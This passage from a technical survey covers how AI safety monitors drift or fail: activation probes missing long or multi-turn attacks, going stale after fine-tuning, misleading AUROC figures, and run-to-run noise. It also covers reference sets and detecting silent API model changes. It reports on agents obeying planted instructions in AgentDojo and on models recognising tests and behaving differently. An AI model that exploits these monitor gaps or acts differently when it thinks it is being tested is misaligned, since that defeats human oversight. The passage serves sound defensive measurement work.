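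Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory. The three repaired probes differ only slightly. Most of the percentages for long attacks correspond to counts out of 231, so the rolling-window probe missed 7 attacks and the AlphaEvolve design missed 11.

Another remedy is a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies those with probe scores in the middle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade used Flash for less than 10% of prompts and had a lower overall error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. The second stage needs its own test on long inputs, because Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks but 55% of long ones.

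Fixing the length problem did not fix errors caused by other changes in the input. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29%. The study also compares only short attacks of under 10,000 tokens with long prompts of close to a million. An operator whose users paste in 50,000 tokens would have to measure both error rates in several length bands to find where they start to change.

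### Updates to the watched model

Developers often change a model after someone has trained a probe on it. They may quantize it (store its numbers with less precision to make it cheaper to run) or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether a probe still works after such changes if nobody retrains it.

Duan tested two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with four monitors that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and prompts the model should refuse. The 12 updates were five kinds of quantization and seven kinds of fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each monitor, Duan trained probes at six layers, five times each on different subsamples, and then froze them. Some quantized versions of Gemma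 had not been published, so the study covered 2,520 combinations (cells) of model, monitor, update, layer, and subsample.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
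| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

LoRA did the same damage whether Duan kept the adapter separate or merged it into the model, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the model is served. According to Duan, quantization and fine-tuning differ in effect because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which also leaves the activations nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such aim and can change them.

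The updated model still contained most of the information the probe needed. In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probe had lost accuracy because it was still reading the old direction.

The private-data monitor was the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of its cells, followed by the monitors for harmful requests (36%), high-stakes situations (21%) and refusal (8%). This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove private data from text, which could have changed the activations that the private-data probe reads. Refusal was Duan's most stable monitor, but Bakker and Louizos trained their own probes on the same set of refusal prompts and saw average losses of 5 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning two Qwen models on refusals.

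The 2,520 cells are also not fully independent, because they come from 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each measured 30 times with related probes. Duan's confidence intervals treat the cells as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. The gap between 2% and at least 43% is large enough to remain with wider intervals, but the evidence for it comes from two models, both much smaller than the ones behind major commercial products.

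#### Predicting which probes will go stale

Rechecking every probe after every update takes work, so Duan tried to predict the damage from facts known beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original quality and how far apart the two classes lie in the activations. Duan compared these predictions with simple tables of past averages, such as the average drop for a given layer under a given type of update.

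For update types absent from its training data, the predictor's ranking of the cells correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table. The predictor also beat the tables on unseen monitors and on unseen updates of a familiar type. On an unseen model, its advantage was only 0.03, below the 0.05 margin Duan had fixed in advance. There were only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from in that test. An operator could use such a ranking to decide which probes to recheck first, but not to justify skipping the check.

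#### Repairing a stale probe without labels

If fine-tuning has only moved the activations, it may be possible to move them back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to A·x instead of the new activation x. This requires the old model or its saved activations, but no labels.

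Duan tried this on 216 cells. The probe was stale enough to need repair in 111 of them, and the map repaired all 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. For private data, where AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, the repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Performance got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random map, so the gain came from matching the right activations.

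These results don't show whether a fixed threshold still works after an update or a repair. Either one can keep the scores in the same order and still shift every score, which can change the error rates at that threshold. Duan also had recalibration of the scores available as a more demanding repair, and no cell needed it. But the criterion was based on AUROC, which ordinary recalibration leaves unchanged because it keeps the order of the scores, so recalibration could hardly have been needed.

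Suppose the score distributions in the running example are bell-shaped and equally wide, and an update raises every score by half a standard deviation. The AUROC stays at 0.991, but the false positive rate rises from 2% to 6% and the flagged share from 2.88% to about 6.9%. After any repair, the operator therefore needs to run harmless cases through the updated model and count how many exceed the old threshold.

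#### Probes that do not depend on one model's coordinates

Bakker and Louizos try to prevent the problem instead of repairing it. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new input by how similar its activations are to those of every anchor. (Unlike the reference items used to check a monitor, anchors need no labels.) The measure is the angle between two lists of activations u and v:

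angle = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, however many numbers the model uses internally, and the probe learns from these angles. In the main version, u and v contain the activations of all layers joined together, so nobody has to match one model's layers to another's. These "relative representations" rely on different models placing similar texts in similar positions relative to one another, even if their internal coordinates differ.

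A probe trained on one model often works on another. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on one model and applied it unchanged to another, choosing the source model by how well its probe worked on the remaining models. Averaged within each type of task, it kept at least 85% of the performance above chance. For unsafe answers in the BeaverTails data set, AUROC was 0.949 on the same model and 0.864 after transfer. But the method can fail without warning. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Losses were also larger when performance was measured as the share of cases caught at a 10% false positive rate rather than by AUROC.

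Probes of this kind also held up better when the same model was fine-tuned. The average AUROC of standard probes fell by 4.8 to 9.8 points, while that of the version that used all layers fell by 0.1 to 4.2 points. The version that used one layer at a time was less reliable, and on the larger model it mostly did worse than a standard probe. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the fine-tuned model did not reliably improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

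An operator with a probe already in service can fit Duan's map after an update, while anchors require a new probe but no work at each update. In their update experiment, Bakker and Louizos compare anchored probes with standard ones but not with Duan's map, so it is unclear which method preserves more. Neither their experiment nor Duan's shows whether a threshold set before an update keeps the same false positive rate afterward.

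### Longer tasks

A monitor for an agent often checks every step, for example every command the agent wants to run. Because a single false alarm can stop the task or bring in a reviewer, the rate that matters to the operator is the false positive rate per task, which depends on the number of steps.

Let p be the chance that the monitor flags a harmless step. The step passes without an alarm with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n steps pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

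1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per task, 5% per step | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| False alarm rate per task, 2% per step | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% |

Suppose a service runs 1,000 harmless tasks a day with a monitor that flags 5% of harmless steps. If the typical task grows from 5 steps to 20, perhaps because a new agent can handle longer jobs, the number of tasks with a false alarm rises from 226 to 642. Testing the monitor on individual steps would not reveal the increase, because it still flags 5% of harmless steps. This also helps explain why the highest-token probe flagged so many long prompts, since every stretch of text is another chance to exceed the threshold.

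Steps in real tasks are not independent. If an agent is working on security software, many of its commands may look suspicious, so false alarms are concentrated in a few tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, without independence, the rate per task lies between p and n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller). At 5% per step and 20 steps, the range is 5% to 100%. The formula shows that the rate per task can be high but doesn't predict it, so the operator has to count the harmless tasks with at least one alarm, separately for short and long tasks.

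If false flags on different steps are independent, the monitor could flag only 0.26% of harmless steps to keep the false-positive rate at 5% for 20-step tasks. This stricter threshold would catch fewer bad steps, though the monitor has several chances to catch a task that contains several of them.

### Why a good AUROC does not protect a threshold

AUROC is the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates, from 0 to 100%. An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases uses only the first twentieth of that range. A monitor that caught no harmful cases at false positive rates up to 5%, and all of them at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.95 but be useless to this operator.

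Real monitors can come close to this. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

Gao audited probes under conditions closer to deployment, with thresholds fixed before the test. One of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The probes read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it read such a result, and predicted whether it would carry out the planted instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless runs.

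One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. But at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to whole cases. Another probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 when Gao calculated it by case, and caught 2 of the 38.

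With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the last-token probe flagged 14 of the 75 cases with harmless attempts (18.7%), and a monitor that combined the probe with text features flagged 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Only the user tasks had changed, not the model or the probe. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in advance and calls the test insufficient because it had fewer, but the number of positive cases does not affect the excess of false alarms.

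Probes did better elsewhere in the audit, on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues. A text-based monitor caught 38% of cases at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless cases. Gao had already seen earlier results on these data, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be.

The monitor with the higher AUROC can also be the wrong choice. In another of Gao's data sets, a probe trained to do well at low false positive rates had a lower AUROC than the standard probe (0.918 against 0.934), but at the 10% setting it caught more cases (81% against 78%) with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

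#### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Gao also calculates how many harmless cases an operator needs before setting a threshold with a stated confidence. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among the harmless cases. Suppose that the true false positive rate at some threshold is 5%. The chance that m independent harmless cases all stay below it is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the highest observed score keeps the rate at or below 5%, the operator needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

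0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

That makes 59 cases. A limit of 10% requires 29, the running example's 2% requires 149, and 1% requires 299. The cases must be independent, so steps from the same task, or repeated attempts at it, do not count as separate cases.

With exactly 59 cases, the threshold is stricter than it needs to be. A new harmless case exceeds the highest of 59 scores with an average probability of 1 in 60, or 1.7%. This is well under the monitor's limit, so the monitor misses cases that a lower threshold would catch. More harmless cases allow a lower threshold. With 372 in one data set, Gao could use the 12th-highest score, for an average rate of 3.2%.

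A monitor's alarm threshold can't be certified with too few harmless cases. In Gao's test on a business web application, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available to set the threshold, so Gao's procedure switched the alarm off. The monitor then produced no false alarms, which would look perfect on a dashboard that didn't also show the alarm was off.

The calculation assumes that future harmless cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. Gao had 100 harmless cases in AgentDojo, well over the minimum, but the false alarm rate was still nearly twice the intended limit. Longer inputs, longer tasks or a fine-tuned model break the same assumption. To keep the guarantee after such a change, an operator has to collect harmless cases under the new conditions and set the threshold again.

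## Setting the baseline: reference items, repeat runs and sample sizes

Even when memory limits, input lengths and model versions stay the same, two measurements of one system usually differ. The spread between such repeats is the noise floor. To find it, an operator runs a null test, measuring the same system twice with the same instrument and recording the difference. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a 3-point drop in a score is drift or chance.

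The noise floor depends on how much randomness the measurement involves. A small classifier that re-scores a saved message should return almost exactly the same number each time, so even a slight difference suggests that the instrument has changed. A judge may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. A harness that runs an agent from scratch usually varies most, because the agent can take different steps on each attempt.

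### How far apart unchanged runs fall

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

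Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. The standard deviation still exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six combinations. Servers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. A tiny difference can change which token is most likely, and every later token depends on that one. In one task, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens. The model then proposed searching for a particular piece of code in one run, but searched only the file where that code seemed likely to be and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other run, it proposed checking the source code more generally, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

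Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs than total scores do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business web applications, reports one task on which the same model scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. The harness reset the applications to the same state before each run, so leftover data did not cause the variation, but changes in the service that runs the model could have.

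The gap between the best and worst run is a poor measure of run-to-run variation because it grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs span 4.6 points on average and a hundred runs span 7.5. A team that runs its harness every night would see a 7.5-point gap within a few months even if nothing had changed. The standard deviation does not grow with the number of runs, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. An estimate of 1.5 points from ten runs is compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7.

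This standard deviation measures variation between repeat runs on the same tasks, which is the right comparison for drift. It is smaller than the usual standard error for 500 tasks (about 2.2 points at a 50% success rate), which also includes variation from the choice of tasks. That variation cancels when the tasks stay the same.

### Null tests and the smallest detectable change

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a null test into an instrument that measures a harder quantity, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tests whether a model turns down resources or influence beyond what its task needs. A second set of the same size tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. A judge labels every answer aligned or not aligned.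 Kaplan used the instrument on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it harmful.

Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On the first set, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone.

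Kaplan also had the judge score the same answers twice, which separates the judge's noise from the model's. The judge repeated its own label on 98.5% of 600 answers. Across six comparisons, it contributed 2–16% of the variability, while the randomness of the models' answers contributed 73–96%. The rest came from real differences between questions. More questions would therefore improve precision, and a better judge would barely help. This may not hold for a judge that marks essays out of ten, because its two marks for the same answer could differ more. An operator can check by running repeats with fresh answers and repeats with saved answers.

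A null test measures noise but cannot detect bias, so a judge that approved every answer would pass it. To show that the instrument responds to real changes, Kaplan created changes of known strength by varying the share of harmful advice in the training data. Compared with training on only correct advice, training on only harmful advice lowered Qwen's share of aligned answers on the first set by 12 points when the model reasoned before answering and by 43 points when it did not.

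The null test also covers only the conditions that varied between the two samples. Kaplan remeasured the unmodified model in every session and found differences of up to about 3 points between server instances. These differences only narrowly exceeded chance, and no longer did once Kaplan excluded answers that took no position, so the evidence for a real server effect is weak. Still, an operator who plans to compare March results with April results should spread the null-test runs over several days and machines, because two runs an hour apart on one server could make the noise floor look too low.

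From the noise floor follows the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that a check would find with a stated probability. Kaplan uses 80%, with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Such a test reacts when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to clear that line 80% of the time, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

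minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

Raising the probability of detection to 90% multiplies the smallest detectable drift by 1.16. With reasoning on, Qwen gave aligned answers to about 95% of the first set of questions, so its answers varied little and Kaplan's check could detect a drift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or on Llama, the smallest drift the check could detect on the same questions was 6.5 to 11 points. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

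Kaplan reports "no drift" as a range. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen's aligned share moved by 1.2 points with reasoning on, and the data ruled out changes of more than about 3 points, leaving aside differences between servers. With reasoning off, the same trained model's aligned share was 30 points lower. A baseline therefore holds only for the configuration in which the operator measured it, and the reasoning setting is one of the conditions to record.

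### How many items to re-score

The same arithmetic gives the size of a reference set. For a judge, the quantity to watch is the gap between its score and the human label on each reference item. If s is the standard deviation of that gap and δ is the shift worth detecting, the number of items is

n = (2.8 × s / δ)²

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.3. Detecting a shift δ of 0.05 in the average gap then takes about 282 re-scored items. Detecting half that shift takes four times as many, because δ is squared.

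Comparing an agent's average score before and after a change requires twice as many runs on each side as the formula gives, because both averages are uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues give these run counts for their median standard deviation.

| Measurement | Standard deviation | Shift to detect | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's gap from human labels | 0.3 | 0.10 | 71 items |
| Judge's gap from human labels | 0.3 | 0.05 | 282 items |
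| Judge's gap from human labels | 0.3 | 0.025 | 1,129 items |
| Agent's score on 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 5 points | 2 runs before, 2 after |
| Agent's score on 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 2 points | 9 runs before, 9 after |
| Agent's score on 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 1 point | 36 runs before, 36 after |

Detecting a 1-point drift in an agent's score takes 18,000 attempts on each side (last row), so most teams will not be able to do it.

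The figure of 282 applies only if the operator already knows the baseline gap exactly. If the baseline comes from a separate set of items, each set needs about 564. Re-scoring the same items usually requires fewer. The human label is the same on both occasions and cancels out, so the change in the gap is the judge's new score minus its old one. The standard deviation of this change is s√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the gaps on the two occasions. At r = 0.5 the operator again needs 282 items, but at r = 0.9 only 57. The null test gives a first estimate of r. Human labels are still needed to show whether the judge has moved towards people's opinion or away from it.

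All of these numbers hold only if the items are independent. Kaplan found that the similarity between paraphrases of one question increased the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three. With three times the variance, a comparison that needs 282 independent items would need 846. Ten messages from one conversation are likely to resemble each other in the same way.

For the monitor in the running example, the main difficulty is finding enough bad messages. Detecting a fall in its true positive rate from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 315 of them, even if the old rate is known exactly. At a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 31,500 randomly chosen messages to find that many. Detecting a doubled false positive rate takes about 480 harmless messages, which are easy to collect. A reference set therefore needs a much higher share of bad messages than the traffic has.

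### Building the reference items

Calibration laboratories keep a check standard, such as a steel weight, and measure it at intervals by the same procedure as their ordinary work. If the reading leaves its usual range, they look for a fault before they trust other results. Saved answers with fixed human labels can serve as a check standard for a judge, saved messages for a monitor, and saved transcripts for scoring code. Checking a harness also requires a model to perform the tasks, and the closest equivalent to a check standard is an open model whose parameters the operator stores and never changes, like the unmodified model that Kaplan ran in every session.

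Exam boards face a related problem when they compare one year's candidates with the next, because the new exam may be easier. They therefore repeat some questions, called anchor items, in both exams. The anchors have to resemble the whole exam in content and difficulty. If one anchor becomes much easier relative to the others from one year to the next, the board drops it, since candidates may have seen it in advance. A model can also learn a reference item, so AI reference items need to be kept secret like anchor items, as well as being stable like a check standard.

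The baseline starts with human labels. At least two people should label each item independently from written rules, and the operator should store the rules and each person's label along with the final one. In Kaplan's check of the judge, an AI assistant labelled all 60 answers and a person labelled 20 of them. That is enough to catch gross faults, but not to track a shift of a few points. When the usage policy changes, the operator can keep the first label and add a second under the new rules, so that old and new readings stay comparable.

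The items should cover the whole range of scores. If all the answers are excellent, their scores have no room to rise when a judge becomes more lenient, so the set cannot show the change. Kaplan had this problem with a second judge, which scored answers from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, 97% of the answers from the model trained on correct advice already had the top score, and this judge also missed the drift that appeared once reasoning was off.

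The reference set should include extra cases near the monitor's threshold. In the running example, raising every score by half a standard deviation newly flags only 4 in 100 randomly chosen harmless items, and it might change no flags in a set of obvious cases. Storing the raw scores as well as the flags would reveal the shift on any item. With extra borderline cases, the set's flagged share no longer estimates the share flagged in traffic unless the operator weights each item by how common its kind is in traffic.

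Each kind of traffic, such as long documents, other languages or multi-step tasks, needs its own items. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found no detectable change in the overall score, although self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points. Detecting a shift of 0.05 separately in each of five kinds of traffic takes 1,410 items. An operator could settle for detecting a shift of 0.10 within each kind, which takes 355 items in total and can still detect a general shift of 0.05.

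Secrecy means keeping the items out of public files and training data, and away from the people who write the judge's prompt, who might otherwise tune it until it agrees with the labels. But every check sends the items to whoever runs the judge. Operators can hold some items in reserve and score them rarely. If agreement with the labels improves on the main set but not on the reserve, the main set has probably leaked. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to verify the results.

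Re-scoring should happen on a fixed schedule and after every known change. Sending the items along with ordinary requests at different hours exposes them to the same servers and load as live traffic. Scoring each item twice keeps the estimate of the noise floor up to date. For 282 items, weekly double scoring takes about 29,000 judge calls a year but no new human labels.

### When labels and traffic age

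A label can become wrong when the world or the policy changes, as with the outdated answers that Jiang and colleagues found in factual benchmarks. Old reference items also stop resembling a system's traffic when people begin to use the system in new ways.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI measured how well old traffic can substitute for new traffic. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. Five newer OpenAI models each rewrote the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

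The estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of about 3 on average. For the six kinds of behaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. One extreme case can strongly affect an average of ratios, so the 37 is only a rough guide. But it makes sense that the errors were larger for these behaviours, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work.

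*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 1.75 times with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 times with the older WildChat data. Some of that difference may come from who took part in WildChat rather than from its age. Both studies measure how often models misbehave, but not how quickly a judge's agreement with people changes as traffic ages.

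Differences between the test setup and the live service explained most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own recent conversations, so that the traffic matched and only the setup differed. Without the setup difference, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Fresh reference items are therefore of limited use if the harness does not run them as the live service would.

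An operator can keep the set current by replacing part of it at intervals, for example a quarter of the items every three months. The old and new items have to run side by side for one period to link the new readings to the old series, as exam boards do with anchor items. Each link adds error. If one link has a standard error of 0.018, which is what 282 items give at s = 0.3, four independent links have a combined standard error of 0.036, which could mask a slow drift. Keeping a small core of items permanently avoids this accumulated error, but the core becomes less and less like live traffic.

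### When the model recognises a test

Reference items can also fail because the system behaves differently when it recognises them. This is mostly a problem for tasks that a live system performs, because a saved answer cannot change when a judge grades it. However, the judge is also a language model and might conceivably grade more carefully if it recognised a calibration check.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation with GPT-5.2, which classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, the model cited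 obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The two results come from different transcripts, so operators would have to test their own reference tasks.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can recognise, which is probably more than it notices unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often models mention testing unprompted, and separately measures whether they can tell tests from real use when asked.

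Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss a lot, because a lack of mentions doesn't prove that the model has noticed nothing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of six open models and could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the probe's reading hardly predicted which answers would give one. With so few mentions, a weak correlation was likely anyway.

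The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1 percentage point in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had limited effect. By contrast, Williams and colleagues used automated monitors, which classified thoughts about testing as influencing GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated use. Kaplan, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

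Kaplan tested directly whether drift depends on how much a question looks like a test. Two judges rated the instrument's questions 6 out of 7 on average for resemblance to a test, and the most test-like questions showed no more or less drift than the others. However, with 30 questions, the analysis could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.3, and it included no real user questions for comparison.

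Test recognition harms drift detection mainly when it changes from one version to the next, since a constant effect would alter the readings before and after a change in the same way. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks when it believes they are real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 20% of the reference tasks, it breaks the rule in 3.4% of them. If the new version recognises 80%, the figure falls to 1.6%. The operator would see violations roughly halve while the rate in real use stayed at 4%. Li and colleagues found that newer models were better at recognising tests, so this is a practical concern. Operators can measure recognition for every version and publish it beside the score, although this relies on the model answering honestly.

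Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Kaplan cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. Customers of a hosted model can't do this. The strength of the adjustment is also another setting that can disturb the measurement. When Heidari and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-32B's activations too strongly, some of its replies were empty.

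Another remedy is to build the reference tasks from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. On three measures of awareness, the rates in these replies were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live traffic. In that comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model normally has to continue an older model's conversations, and the older model's style may reveal the test. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and that regenerating up to nine of its last messages did not remove the effect.

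Tools cause more trouble, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model asked to pick the real version chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. But the simulator adds another language model to the harness, whose version can also change.

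The method will also usually miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were on average only as accurate as assuming that each kind of bad behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, although the simulation did better for most of the rates that changed by half or more. Reference tasks drawn from real conversations become outdated as fast as the traffic changes, so the operator has to replace them often and accept the error added by linking each new set to the last.

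## Checking whether the served model has changed

Re-scoring reference items shows how a judge grades on the day of the check. Between checks, the company that hosts the judge can fine-tune it, quantize it or move it to other hardware without telling customers. The same can happen to a monitor or a system under test that the operator reaches over an API. Operators who run a model themselves can compare its files with a saved copy. Customers of a hosted model see only its replies, so they need a test that detects changes from those replies and is cheap enough to run every hour.

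### Why identical requests get different replies

An obvious test is to send the same prompt on two days and see whether the replies match. They often differ even when nothing has changed. For each token it could write next, a language model computes a number zᵢ, the token's logit, and the serving software converts the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so two replies to the same prompt soon diverge. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit, so the draw is no longer random.

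Replies can still differ at temperature 0, as they did in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, because the logits vary slightly between requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

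The order of the additions depends partly on other customers' requests, because servers process requests in batches. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a customer can get varying results even if the computation is deterministic for a given batch, because the same request lands in different batches. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that found the same problem on graphics processors (GPUs), ordinary processors and TPUs, Google's AI chips.

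Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two replies diverged from there. They tested four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

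Operators who host their own model can remove most of this variation. Yuan and colleagues found almost no variation with 32-bit arithmetic, and LMSYS offers software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that software and unchanged hardware, checking whether replies are identical is again a reasonable test. API customers usually cannot choose either option.

### Log-probability tracking

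Logits vary even when the model hasn't changed, so customers have to test whether the average logits have moved. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities at temperature 1. Some APIs return them on request for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The random sampling of the output token doesn't affect them, so the only remaining noise is numerical.

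The prompt is the single letter "x", and the reply is one token long. (Prompts of about 33 tokens improved detection by only about 1 point of AUROC.) Suppose an operator sends this request four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and the API returns log-probabilities for three tokens:

| Request | "Hi" | "The" | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.50 | −1.40 | −2.50 |
| Monday 2 | −0.52 | −1.38 | −2.52 |
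| Monday 3 | −0.48 | −1.43 | −2.49 |
| Monday 4 | −0.50 | −1.39 | −2.49 |
| Monday average | −0.50 | −1.40 | −2.50 |
| Tuesday 1 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −2.55 |
| Tuesday 2 | −0.62 | −1.18 | −2.57 |
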